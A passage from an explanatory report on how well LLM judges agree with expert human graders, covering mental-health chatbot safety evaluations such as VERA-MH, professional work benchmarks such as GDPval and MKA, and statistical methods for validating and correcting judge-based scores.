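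## Chatbot conversations about suicide risk graded by clinicians

HealthBench's physicians graded one reply at a time, but some chatbot failures appear only over a whole conversation. VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) tests how chatbots respond to users who may be at risk of suicide. Spring Health, the mental health company that developed VERA-MH, has compared the test's LLM judge with clinicians twice. Agreement was poor the first time and much better the second.

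### Why clinicians graded whole conversations

*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) points out that each reply may look harmless while the conversation as a whole puts the user at risk. A user may mention suicidal thoughts only in passing, after many turns. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) adds that a reply that is safe once can become harmful if the chatbot keeps repeating it.

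This makes each label slow to produce, because the clinician has to read the whole conversation and remember what the user has disclosed. A fixed script also wouldn't work, because what a user says next depends on the chatbot's last reply. VERA-MH therefore has one language model play the user, following a written profile, while the chatbot under test responds. A third model, the judge, then grades the finished conversation on five dimensions. In the current wording, these are whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of what an AI should do.

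### The pilot of October 2025

Fifteen licensed clinicians graded an early set of conversations, with at least three clinicians per conversation. They produced 75 gradings, apparently covering at most 25 conversations. They rated each dimension as best practice, a missed opportunity or neutral response, actively damaging, or not relevant.

Two clinicians gave the same rating 43% of the time. Their agreement ranged from 36% on whether the chatbot took appropriate action to 48% on whether it detected risk. The judge matched individual clinicians 41% of the time on whether the chatbot asked about risk and 60% on whether it validated the user's feelings. Overall, the judge matched individual clinicians about 49% of the time, based on the published counts.

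The judge therefore agreed with the clinicians more often than they agreed with each other, and by that standard it could have replaced one of them. But it gave the top rating 88% of the time, compared with 46% for the clinicians. The clinicians rated the chatbot's behaviour as actively damaging about 26 times (7% of their ratings), and the judge never did. A judge that always gave the top rating would have matched the clinicians 46% of the time, which is also more than the clinicians' 43% agreement with each other. The real judge's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance from how often each side used each rating, was only about 0.1.

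Belli and colleagues blame the clinicians' low agreement on limited training and unclear distinctions between the ratings.

### What changed before the second round

Spring Health revised the rubric, partly in response to public comments. The three main ratings became "Best Practice", "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm" and "High Potential for Harm", so that graders had to consider how much harm a fault could cause.

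Clinicians also received a form with 30 items, each describing a specific behaviour and linked to a rating. Each dimension gets the rating of the most severe item that applies. For example, in the dimension on asking about risk, one clear and direct question about the user's safety can earn the top rating. Needlessly repeating such questions is rated suboptimal, and failing to ask when there are signs of risk is rated as having high potential for harm. The judge received the same items and instructions.

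Before grading, the clinicians went through training and calibration, in which graders practise on examples until they apply the rubric in similar ways. To check for drift, a gradual change in how people apply a rubric, the researchers measured agreement after every 30 conversations. They also gave the clinicians general feedback at these points. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.81 for the first 30 conversations, 0.78 for the first 60 and 0.77 for all 90. The researchers saw no meaningful drift, but each block of 30 came from a different chatbot, so slight drift would look the same as a chatbot whose conversations were harder to grade.

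### The validation study of February 2026

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) generated 90 conversations from ten user profiles. Three models each played every user in one conversation with each chatbot (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro). They limited conversations to 20 turns or 4,000 words, which kept the clinicians' grading time roughly constant.

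Six Spring Health clinicians with 8 to 21 years of experience graded the conversations. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists graded each conversation independently, without knowing which chatbot had produced it. Reading 4,000 words takes about 16 minutes at 250 words a minute. If reading and filling in the form took 25 minutes each time, the 270 gradings would have taken about 112 hours. Belli and colleagues estimate that the current automated evaluation costs about $220 per chatbot, including the simulated conversations.

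The three clinicians' alpha was 0.77. The researchers then compared four judges with the clinicians' consensus, which was nearly always the rating that at least two of them chose.

| Judge | Alpha with the consensus | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.75–0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.75–0.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.78 | 0.71–0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.70–0.84 |

As in earlier cases, comparison with a majority favours the judge, so comparison with individual clinicians is fairer. Pairs of clinicians disagreed on 229 of 1,350 comparisons, and GPT-4o disagreed with individual clinicians on 232 of 1,350. GPT-4o therefore matched a clinician about as often as another clinician did, and its higher alpha with the consensus is probably due to the majority vote used to form that consensus.

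Bentley and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the psychologist alone and found an alpha of 0.80. This adds little, because the psychologist differed from the consensus on only 7 of 450 ratings.

### Missed dangerous cases and other problems behind the average

The judges caught between 77% and 85% of the roughly 100 consensus ratings of high potential for harm, so each missed about 15 to 24. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha but caught the fewest, while GPT-5.2 caught the most despite a lower alpha. The main alpha gives a missed high-harm rating the same weight as any other disagreement, so a team that chose its judge by alpha alone would have picked the one that missed the most high-harm ratings.

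Nearly all of this dangerous behaviour consisted of omissions. As a judge, GPT-4o gave the worst rating 98 times: 45 times because the chatbot hadn't properly checked whether the user was safe, 50 because it hadn't guided the user to suitable help, and three because it had said something harmful. Judges in other studies were poor at noticing omissions, but the form used here lists exactly which actions to look for, which probably helps. The detection rates provide very little evidence about how well judges catch harmful statements, because there were so few.

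The most common disagreement between clinicians rating the same behaviour, 63 of the 229, was between the best and the worst rating. This can happen because a single item on the form can move a dimension from one extreme to the other. For example, one clinician might accept a gently worded question as asking directly about safety, while another might not. The majority vote hides these disagreements, so a chatbot can receive the top rating even though one of three clinicians saw a high potential for harm. A developer would do better to review these cases individually, since they may reveal either a dangerous reply or a badly written item.

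GPT-4o also appeared balanced overall, grading more harshly than the consensus as often as it graded more leniently. But when it differed from the consensus, it was usually too harsh on guiding users to human help and too lenient on asking about risk and respecting the limits of AI.

Agreement varied by chatbot. GPT-4o's alpha with the consensus was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 on those with Gemini 3 Pro. The other judges showed a similar pattern, and the clinicians also agreed with each other most about GPT-4o, so self-preference may not explain the gap. During practice, the clinicians had been less consistent on chatbots that gave longer replies covering several things at once. If such replies explain the gap, the overall agreement figure may not hold for newer chatbots that write this way.

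GPT-4o also agreed with clinicians more when the user was at imminent risk and spoke about it openly. Agreement was lower when the user disclosed less, which is when a chatbot is most likely to miss the risk. Each group is small, so the exact differences are uncertain.

### Why no single change can take the credit

Raw agreement allows a direct comparison between the two rounds.

| Share of identical ratings | Pilot | Validation study |
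|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians | 43% | 83% |
| Judge and one clinician | about 49% | 83% |

Belli and colleagues credit the item-by-item structure with making both clinicians and judges more consistent. That is plausible, but Spring Health also changed the rating categories, the training, the graders, the conversations and the judge. A better judge model can't explain why the clinicians agreed more with each other. Their greater agreement could explain part of the judge's improvement, because a judge can't agree with all the clinicians when they disagree with each other.

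A Chinese study gives some reason to doubt that specific questions are enough. In *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade replies to people in crisis using three different prompts, and compared its scores with those of mental health professionals. The correlation with the professionals' scores was 0.27 for a single overall score and 0.15 for five yes-or-no questions. It was 0.48 for the researchers' own yes-or-no prompt, which included examples of how experts reason through a case, though the two yes-or-no prompts may have differed in other ways too. But on pairs of replies without ties, the overall score agreed with the professionals slightly more often than the researchers' prompt did, 84% against 79%.

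Spring Health could separate some of the causes with two inexpensive experiments. To test the structure, it could run the same judge on the 90 conversations twice, first with the whole rubric at once and then one item at a time, which would require no new human labels. To test the training, it could train one of two groups of new clinicians and then have both grade the same conversations with the same form.

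### What simulated users and in-house graders leave open

The clinicians rated the simulated users' realism from 1 to 5, with averages of 3.4 for how the users presented their problems and 2.9 for how they communicated. Clinicians remarked that the users repeated themselves.

The users also didn't always follow their profiles. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 72% of the time, and when they didn't match, the clinicians usually rated the risk lower than intended. Their ratings of how openly the user disclosed that risk matched the profile only 37% of the time. VERA-MH may therefore include fewer conversations with subtle hints of risk than its designers planned.

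Each of the ten profiles appears in nine conversations, so the 90 conversations aren't independent. If the judge's errors on conversations with the same profile had a correlation of 0.2, the formula used earlier for SummEval would give an effective sample size of about 35. Bentley and colleagues calculated their intervals as if the conversations were independent, so they are probably too narrow.

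Dangerous behaviour was also common in the simulated conversations, making up 24% of the clinicians' ratings. Suppose a judge catches 80% of dangerous cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others, which is close to GPT-4o's performance when compared with individual clinicians' ratings. When 24% of cases are dangerous, about 83% of its flags are correct. If only 1% were dangerous, as might happen in ordinary use, about 14% of its flags would be correct. A company using the judge to monitor real conversations would need people to sort through many false alarms, and the judge would still miss a fifth of the dangerous cases.

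The six graders work for the same company and share its procedures and training, so they may agree more than clinicians from different institutions would. One of them had also helped write the user profiles. The researchers left out that clinician's ratings of realism and risk level, but apparently kept their safety ratings. All the researchers work for Spring Health and hold equity in it, so they have an interest in VERA-MH being accepted.

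An alpha of 0.77 establishes only that trained Spring Health clinicians apply their company's rubric in much the same way. The ratings may still be right, but other clinicians might object to the rubric itself, since the profession has no settled standard for how a chatbot should respond to suicide risk. They can check because Spring Health has published the conversations and the clinicians' ratings, and no patient's privacy is at stake.

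VERA-MH has also changed since the study. By May 2026 it had 100 user profiles, conversations of up to 30 turns and up to 35 questions for the judge. The judge answers these one at a time and skips the remaining questions in a dimension once it finds a fault. These changes may improve the evaluation, but the agreement figures come from the earlier version.

### Replies to users with symptoms of psychosis

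In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) gave judges a simpler task. They adapted 16 published case descriptions into messages from users with delusions or hallucinations, and collected a reply to each message from each of four models, 64 in all. Two people and three LLM judges answered seven yes-or-no questions about each reply. Psychologists and psychiatrists had helped write the questions, but the two people had no clinical training.

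The two human graders agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80. Against the labels they settled on after resolving their disagreements, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi K2 0.56. Settled labels should be easier to match than one person's answers, so Gemini was probably a little less accurate than either grader. A majority vote of the three judges reached 0.74, so adding the two weaker judges to Gemini did not help.

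The vote almost always matched the human graders on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, with a kappa of 0.97. The kappa was only 0.34 on whether a reply encouraged or built on a delusion, one of the main dangers the study was designed to detect. A missing referral is easy to recognise, but judging whether a reply supports a delusion requires interpreting what the reply implies.

Raters can agree closely on a question even if it is the wrong one to ask. Under one of the seven questions, challenging or questioning a delusion counts as a fault, but elsewhere Reese and colleagues cite clinical guidance that encourages patients to re-evaluate their beliefs and consider other explanations. Two people without clinical training can apply the written rule consistently, while clinicians might disagree about when encouraging re-evaluation becomes a harmful challenge.

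### A thousand counselling conversations

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study. Each of 1,000 messages from people seeking support had ten replies, one from a person and nine from models. Three experts with psychiatric training scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

The experts spent 5 to 10 minutes on each message and its ten replies. That is 70 grades, so each grade took less than nine seconds, including the reading, which is partly how the study could be so large. The total of 80 to 170 hours is about enough to grade the data once, which suggests that only one expert graded most replies.

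Four LLM judges graded the same replies. Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all 1,000 conversations before calculating agreement with the experts, so the ICCs measure how well a judge orders nine models, not how well it grades a single reply. By this measure, agreement was excellent on guidance, with ICCs of 0.85 to 0.95, and poor to moderate on safety, at 0.26 to 0.69. The low safety figures are hard to interpret because the experts gave every model an average between 4.5 and 5, which left few differences to rank.

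The averages are better evidence of leniency. All four judges scored empathy 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than the experts did. The pilot judge for VERA-MH and the judge in the Chinese study were also too lenient. GPT-4o showed no overall leniency with the 30-item form, so leniency may depend on how much discretion the judge has.

### Empathy on 21 scales

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) shows how much agreement can vary within a single subject. The study used 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The conversations came from four collections, each with its own questions about empathy, 21 questions in total. Three communication researchers, all co-authors of the study, answered the questions with minimal training.

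Agreement between pairs of these experts ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.11 to 0.84. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given three examples scored by experts, and its agreement with the experts' median score ranged from 0.17 to 0.86. Crowd workers agreed with the experts much less on most questions.

| Question about the supporter's replies | Pairs of experts | Gemini and the experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Did they encourage the person to say more? | 0.62–0.73 | 0.86 |
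| Did they give practical advice? | 0.69–0.81 | 0.74 |
| Did they paraphrase to show understanding? | 0.37–0.47 | 0.59 |
| Were they relevant? | 0.44–0.58 | 0.23 |
| Did they dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.35–0.51 | 0.17 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that models are generally reliable where experts are reliable, and the two sets of kappas do tend to rise and fall together (correlation 0.67). In the last two rows, however, the experts agreed moderately and Gemini did much worse. Each figure is based on only 50 conversations, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, dismissing someone's emotions is the most clearly harmful behaviour on the list, and a developer who relied on Gemini's median kappa of 0.60 would not know that the judge was weakest there.

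Experts' grades may also differ from how the recipient felt. In one collection, the people who described their problems rated the replies they received. On six of nine questions, crowd workers' grades were closer to these ratings than experts' grades were. Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowd workers and recipients may simply both have been generous. Still, a judge that matches experts on empathy may not predict whether a reply comforts the person who receives it.

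Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the range from 0.17 to 0.86 to argue that people should review more of the grades on qualities where a judge predicts them poorly, and fewer on the others.

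## Professional work products graded by people in the occupation

A clinician can grade a chatbot conversation by reading only the conversation. A financial model, a legal brief or a set of engineering drawings takes longer to grade, because the grader has to study the files behind it and decide whether it would be acceptable at work. Researchers have asked professionals either to choose the better of two whole deliverables or to check one deliverable against a list of criteria. Graders agree far more often when they check criteria, but that doesn't make criteria the better measure of quality.

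### Comparing whole deliverables in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of models on work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable the professional produced. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, which take a professional nearly seven hours on average.

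Other people in the same occupation then compared a model's deliverable with the professional's, without being told which was which. For the main results, three graders compared each of three outputs per task:

3 outputs × 3 graders × 220 tasks = 1,980 comparisons per model

Each comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model required roughly 2,000 hours of expert time, about a full working year for one person. OpenAI tested seven models. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a grader's first review of a task, at 109 minutes, costs $86 based on median wages. At that rate, 2,000 hours would cost about $95,000, though graders this experienced would probably charge more.

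An overall preference can reflect qualities that are hard to write down, such as whether a slide deck looks professional, but it doesn't show which qualities decided the choice. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for appearance and GPT-5 for accuracy, and two graders could reasonably weigh these differently.

A preference also doesn't show how serious a fault is. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. About half the ratings were "acceptable but subpar" and 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic". In the remaining 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

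### What 66% and 71% agreement mean

OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. To measure agreement, the researchers gave each verdict a score of 1 if it favoured the model, 0 if it favoured the professional and 0.5 for a tie:

agreement = 1 − |expert's score − automated grader's score|

Opposite preferences count as 0 agreement, and a preference paired with a tie counts as half. On average, the automated grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, and two experts agreed 70.8% of the time. Both figures use individual experts' verdicts, so the grader doesn't benefit from comparison with a majority vote.

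The accuracy gap may be larger than these five points. Under the simple model of independent errors used earlier, and ignoring ties, experts who agree 71% of the time are each right about 82% of the time, while the automated grader would be right about 74% of the time.

Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work only 12.5% of the time, so a grader that always chose the professional's work would have agreed with them on about 88% of GPT-4o's comparisons, depending on the number of ties. Across the four OpenAI models with published win rates, it would have agreed about 71% of the time, as often as two experts agreed across all the models tested. Yet it would be useless, because it would give every model a win rate of zero. Agreement was highest on the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

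As on MT-Bench, a judge could exceed the experts' 71% agreement by choosing the answer most experts prefer. A judge that did this when comparing research reports would match a single expert about 86% of the time, which is higher than the 71.4% agreement among experts that *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) treats as a practical ceiling.

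### Why OpenAI still recommends expert graders

OpenAI offers the automated grader because expert grading is expensive, but calls it experimental and doesn't consider it a full substitute. The researchers left 12 of the 220 tasks out of the agreement figures because of the grader's practical limits, so the 66% covers only the tasks it could handle. The grader has no internet access, so it can't grade a task that involves finding music online. It can run only Python, which ruled out three software tasks. Missing fonts can change how it renders a document, and it processes sounds other than speech poorly.

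The grader also agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own outputs, although low agreement doesn't show which side the grader favoured. The grader is therefore least reliable on the models that OpenAI most needs to test. If it consistently prefers one developer's style, averaging 1,980 comparisons wouldn't remove that bias.

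The size of the gap matters less than these faults, and a small study would struggle to distinguish 66% from 71% at all.

### Grading against a written list in MKA

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) used much narrower grading questions. The Google DeepMind benchmark has 200 tasks from 83 occupations that depend on drawings, scans, maps or charts. A professional spent three to eight hours on each task, collecting the files, producing a reference deliverable and writing the rubric. A second professional with the same job profile reviewed it. The rubrics average 71 yes-or-no criteria, weighted from 1 to 5.

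So writing the whole benchmark took 600 to 1,600 hours, not counting the reviews. That is less time than GDPval's experts spent grading one model, and Google can reuse the rubrics for every later model.

The judge is GPT-6 Luna, working as an agent that can open the deliverable, view its pages as images and inspect spreadsheet formulas. It doesn't receive the task's input files. Each criterion includes the expected value or feature, so the judge doesn't need to solve the task.

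For validation, three experts independently checked one deliverable for each of 50 tasks.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Two experts give the same verdict | 99.8% |
| Judge and an expert give the same verdict | 96.2% |
| Judge passes a criterion that most experts failed | 7.1% of failed criteria |
| Judge fails a criterion that most experts passed | 2.1% of passed criteria |

MKA's judge had a kappa of 0.91 with the experts, so the high agreement isn't explained by some verdicts being more common than others. But the judge disagreed with an expert on 3.8% of verdicts, about 19 times as often as another expert did. In GDPval, the grader disagreed with an expert 34% of the time, and experts disagreed with each other 29% of the time. If a judge has to agree with experts as often as another expert does, which is often the test for physicians' yes-or-no criteria, GDPval's grader comes closer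 to passing, even though MKA's judge disagrees with people far less.

The judge sometimes wrongly passed a deliverable that committed to a wrong value and mentioned the right one only as an alternative. A client would probably use the wrong value.

The 96.2% agreement may not apply to the whole benchmark. Singh and colleagues tested only criteria with weights of 3 to 5 and removed redundant passing checks from high-scoring tasks. Removing easy passes probably lowered agreement, while leaving out minor formatting checks may have raised it.

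### Agreement on criteria and the quality of the work

MKA's experts agreed so closely because the rubric's author had already made the difficult decisions. One published example asks for a report on which council buildings in Nottingham are best suited to rooftop solar panels. The rubric's author has to decide which buildings are correct, how much error to allow in the figures and how much weight to give the maps. The graders then only check the report against those decisions. If the author made a poor assumption, the experts and the judge could agree perfectly and still reward the wrong report.

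*FinAutoRubric* (2026), which presents a method for generating rubrics for financial research, found confirmed errors in expert-written rubrics. Three financial analysts each preferred the generated rubrics overall. Most of the exceptions came from benchmarks where the two rubrics differed on whether to score intermediate steps, which is a choice about what counts as good work rather than a matter of fact.

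A better test of a rubric is whether its scores put good work above worse work. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had people grade outputs of three known quality levels, both by comparing two outputs directly and by scoring them with a rubric. They put the better output first 67% of the time in direct comparisons, but only 54% of the time with the rubric, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 50%. The two outputs received the same score on about three-quarters of the rubric criteria that award points.

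In the direct comparisons, two annotators agreed only 55% of the time. Independent graders who are each right 67% of the time would agree roughly that often, and combining several of their votes would give a much more accurate answer. Combining rubric scores doesn't help in the same way if the rubric measures the wrong things, even when graders agree closely. However, the result comes from 30 tasks and one set of rubrics, and criteria written to separate good work from excellent work might do better.

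GDPval may provide another example. Singh and colleagues used the rubrics that accompany its public tasks to grade Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 88.1% with a tool for viewing images and 88.2% without it. They conclude that GDPval doesn't require vision because the important information is available as text. But in the original human comparisons, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. An agent that can't see its own slides might make more formatting mistakes, so the rubrics may be missing them. Gemini may also format documents well without seeing them. Only a human comparison of the two sets of deliverables could show which explanation is right.

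### Business cases graded with different rubrics

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when graders don't share a rubric. The benchmark has 615 questions from business school cases, such as whether a hospital should promote an excellent clinician who works badly with colleagues. A language model turned each instructor's solution into a checklist, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded answers against it.

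Three people with experience grading business cases all graded the same ten answers. For each answer, they each wrote their own rubric and graded with it before seeing the automatic rubric or score. The automatic scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the human scores and were 6.4 percentage points higher on average. The human scores for one answer ranged from 0% to 100%.

The automatic score was within ten points of a person's score in 12 of 30 pairs (40%), and two people's scores were within ten points of each other in 14 of 30 (46.7%). Patel and colleagues describe these rates as close, but each is based on only 30 pairs. The correlation is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9 if the ten answers are treated as independent observations.

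After seeing the automatic results, the graders accepted every rubric and 96% of the scores. This is weaker evidence than their own grades because they may have partly deferred to the judge. But it does suggest that several rubrics can seem valid for the same question, and that the choice among them can greatly change the score.

The judge's leniency may inflate the leading models' scores, which are above 87%, but two judges from other developers ranked the three main models in the same order. The judges often disagreed about that order on individual questions. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may not penalise a false statement if the checklist doesn't cover it.

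### Student projects in roughly the right order, with the wrong marks

Sharing a rubric doesn't guarantee that graders apply the same standard either. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models mark 56 undergraduate projects that teaching assistants had already marked. The comparison covers 22 rubric items worth 100 points. The table shows six of the seven models.

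| Model | Average difference from teaching assistants | Correlation with their marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 points | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 points | 0.71 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 points | 0.69 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 points | 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | −6.3 points | 0.46 |

Opus 5.5 ranked the projects most like the teaching assistants did, but it would have given about 39 to a typical project they marked 80. Haiku 4.5 was the worst at ranking the projects, but a department that chose its judge by average mark alone would have picked it because its average was closest to the teaching assistants'.

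The low marks don't prove that the models misread the rubric. Teaching assistants may be generous to students who are still learning, and the models might have applied the written standard more literally. Without a second set of human marks, we also can't tell whether 0.74 is low for this task. But if the purpose is to mark students as the course does, a 41-point difference is an error whatever its cause.

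The models' grades agreed more with each other than with the teaching assistants' grades. On projects written by models, the correlations between six of the seven model graders ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. Those projects included complete failures, which make high correlations easier to reach, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the ones for the teaching assistants. Agreement among model judges can't replace a check against human grades, because the models may share a standard that people don't use.

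Alexander also planted seven faults, one at a time, in a model-written project that had scored well. The unchanged version averaged 95%. The average fell only to 92% with the wrong main finding, and to 90% without a statistical adjustment that the paper claimed to make. Only invented data lowered the score substantially, because the rubric gives such projects zero. Six of the seven models applied that rule, but Haiku 4.5 still gave full marks.

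The models may have deducted so little because they missed the faults, or because they noticed them and took a few points off one of 26 items. In the second case, the problem is the rubric, because adding up points lets a project with a false conclusion earn an excellent mark. A person asked whether the work was fit to use could reject it for that one fault.

### How RAND's judges compare with non-expert people

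In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM judge with a rubric could replace graders without relevant expertise. Administrative assistants graded 141 school essays, and research assistants with little training in biology graded 48 technical answers. GPT-4.1 graded the same work with the same rubrics. The researchers measured how far each grade was from the experts' grade, as a share of the grading scale.

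On essays, GPT-4.1's average error was 3 percentage points lower than the non-experts' error of about 16%. On biology, its error was 1.5 points lower after adjusting for differences between graders, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 5 points and statistically significant. Only three people graded each set, so the comparison depends heavily on who they were.

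The study also tested whether judges do better when the rubric is broken into smaller parts. For essays, a language model split the experts' single 1-to-6 scale into criteria and subcriteria. GPT-4o's error rose from 11.9% with the original rubric to 15.5% with the split one, while GPT-4.1's barely changed. The experts had graded each essay as a whole, and a sum of separate scores may lose some of what they considered.

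In biology, the experts had graded with lists of required items. Checking one item at a time cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, from 26.3% to 15.5%, but gave GPT-4.1 no clear benefit. Splitting the task therefore seems most useful when experts have defined quality as a list and the judge is too weak to apply the whole list at once.

Each assistant took about five hours to grade 47 essays, at a cost of $300. GPT-4.1 took ten seconds and cost 19 cents. Dev and colleagues point out that this comparison assumes expert grades already exist. Without them, the researchers couldn't have known whether GPT-4.1's grades or the assistants' grades were closer to an expert's.

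## How far a small budget of expert labels goes

Developers need expert grades to tell how accurate a judge is, but the price limits how many they collect. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. At $500 an hour, a grade that takes five minutes costs about $42, and 100 grades cost about $4,200.

A budget for experts can also go toward preparing the test questions. For *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) paid 38 people, apparently mostly graduate students, $48,700 to prepare and clean exam questions, or about 62 cents for each of the 78,009 questions they kept. They spent another $10,000 to have 18 experts grade models' answers. Those grades mattered for choosing a judge, because GPT-4o agreed with the experts at a kappa of about 0.90, while two other judges averaged only 0.40 to 0.49.

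The precision of a percentage depends on the number of labels. If a judge agrees with an expert on a share p of n independent outputs, the 95% margin of error is about:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

| Expert labels | Margin of error at 70% agreement |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±18 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 400 | ±4.5 points |
| 1,600 | ±2.2 points |

If a judge agrees with the experts on 70 of 100 labeled items, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. Halving that margin takes 400 labels, and the extra 300 would cost $12,500 at the oncologists' price.

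Comparing two rates takes far more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one in GDPval, between 66% and 71% agreement, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 1,350 independent comparisons in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.66 × 0.34 + 0.71 × 0.29) / 0.05² ≈ 1,350

Using the same outputs for both comparisons would probably reduce this number, because hard outputs would then lower both rates. Taking many outputs from the same few tasks would increase it.

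### Replacing the experts once a judge passes a test

Researchers disagree about what to do with expert labels after a judge has done well on them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) argue in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that a judge can replace human graders if it passes their test, which needs at least three graders and 50 to 100 outputs. *BenGER* applied the test to German legal reasoning.

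Suppose three physicians grade 100 answers, and the test compares the judge and one of the physicians by how close their grades are to those of the other two. If the judge is closer on 15 answers, the physician is closer on 20, and they tie on 65, then ties count for both, so the judge is at least as close on 80% of the answers and the physician on 85%.

Because human grades cost more, Calderon and colleagues subtract an allowance from the human's figure before comparing it with the judge's, so the judge doesn't have to close this five-point gap. In this example, the judge beats the physician convincingly with an allowance of 20 points (p = 0.007) but not with one of 10 (p = 0.20). The test also corrects for repeating this comparison with each physician. A pass means only that any shortfall in the judge's accuracy relative to a physician's is probably smaller than the allowance the researchers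 chose.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one of four prompting techniques. This count is generous because trying many combinations raises the chance that one passes by luck.

The original test suits studies in which the same people grade everything. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement, which would help with collections like HealthBench, where 186 physicians each graded different cases. It repeatedly resamples the outputs, draws a few human grades for each, and replaces one of those grades with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement in the panels that include it is not meaningfully lower than in the all-human panels. About 100 outputs are often enough. Models passed in about half of the real-world set-ups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

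### The case for keeping expert labels in every estimate

Kim proposes that experts rate a random sample of outputs in every evaluation, while the judge rates all of them. The goal is still to estimate how experts would rate the outputs, and the judge's ratings are used only to make that estimate more precise. Kim objects to the usual practice of collecting expert ratings, showing that a judge agrees with them, and then relying on the judge alone.

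*Neither Valid nor Reliable*, which Kim cites, supports this by arguing that high agreement doesn't show that the judge and the experts are measuring the same quality. The judge that only rewards copied text, for example, would look competent on SummEval but could mark down a newer model's accurate paraphrases. More labels on the old summaries wouldn't reveal the problem, but a few dozen on the new model's summaries might.

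Kim's design protects against this better than a one-time test because each evaluation includes fresh labels. It doesn't help if the experts themselves grade the wrong thing, as they may when a rubric omits something important. It also estimates only averages, so a test like Calderon and colleagues' is more relevant for a judge that filters individual outputs.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's mistakes

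When a judge only passes or fails each output, a developer can correct its pass rate with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. The judge passes some good outputs correctly and some bad ones by mistake:

judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

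true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction, which dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Its example is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If the judge passes 70% of outputs, the true share of good outputs is (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or about 67%. Out of 1,000 outputs, 667 would be good, and the judge would pass 600 of those and 100 of the 333 bad ones.

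The correction is small here because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. They cancel exactly when the true rate is 75%. This judge overstates rates below that and understates rates above it. It also shrinks differences between models, so a real improvement of 10 points shows up as only 6.

A judge can also show an improvement that doesn't exist. Suppose a second model's outputs are also good 67% of the time, but its mistakes are more persuasive, which lowers the judge's specificity to 0.6. The judge would pass 73% of its outputs, making it appear three points better than the first model. To correct for this, the developer needs to estimate the judge's specificity separately for each model.

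The formula becomes unreliable when a judge is barely better than guessing, because the denominator approaches zero and magnifies small errors. It can also return impossible rates. If the judge in the example passed only 25% of a model's outputs, the corrected rate would be −8%, which Lee and colleagues would report as zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimation itself and allows them to differ between kinds of output.

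### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a more general method that also works for numerical grades. It starts from the judge's average and corrects it by the average gap between expert and judge on a random sample that both have graded:

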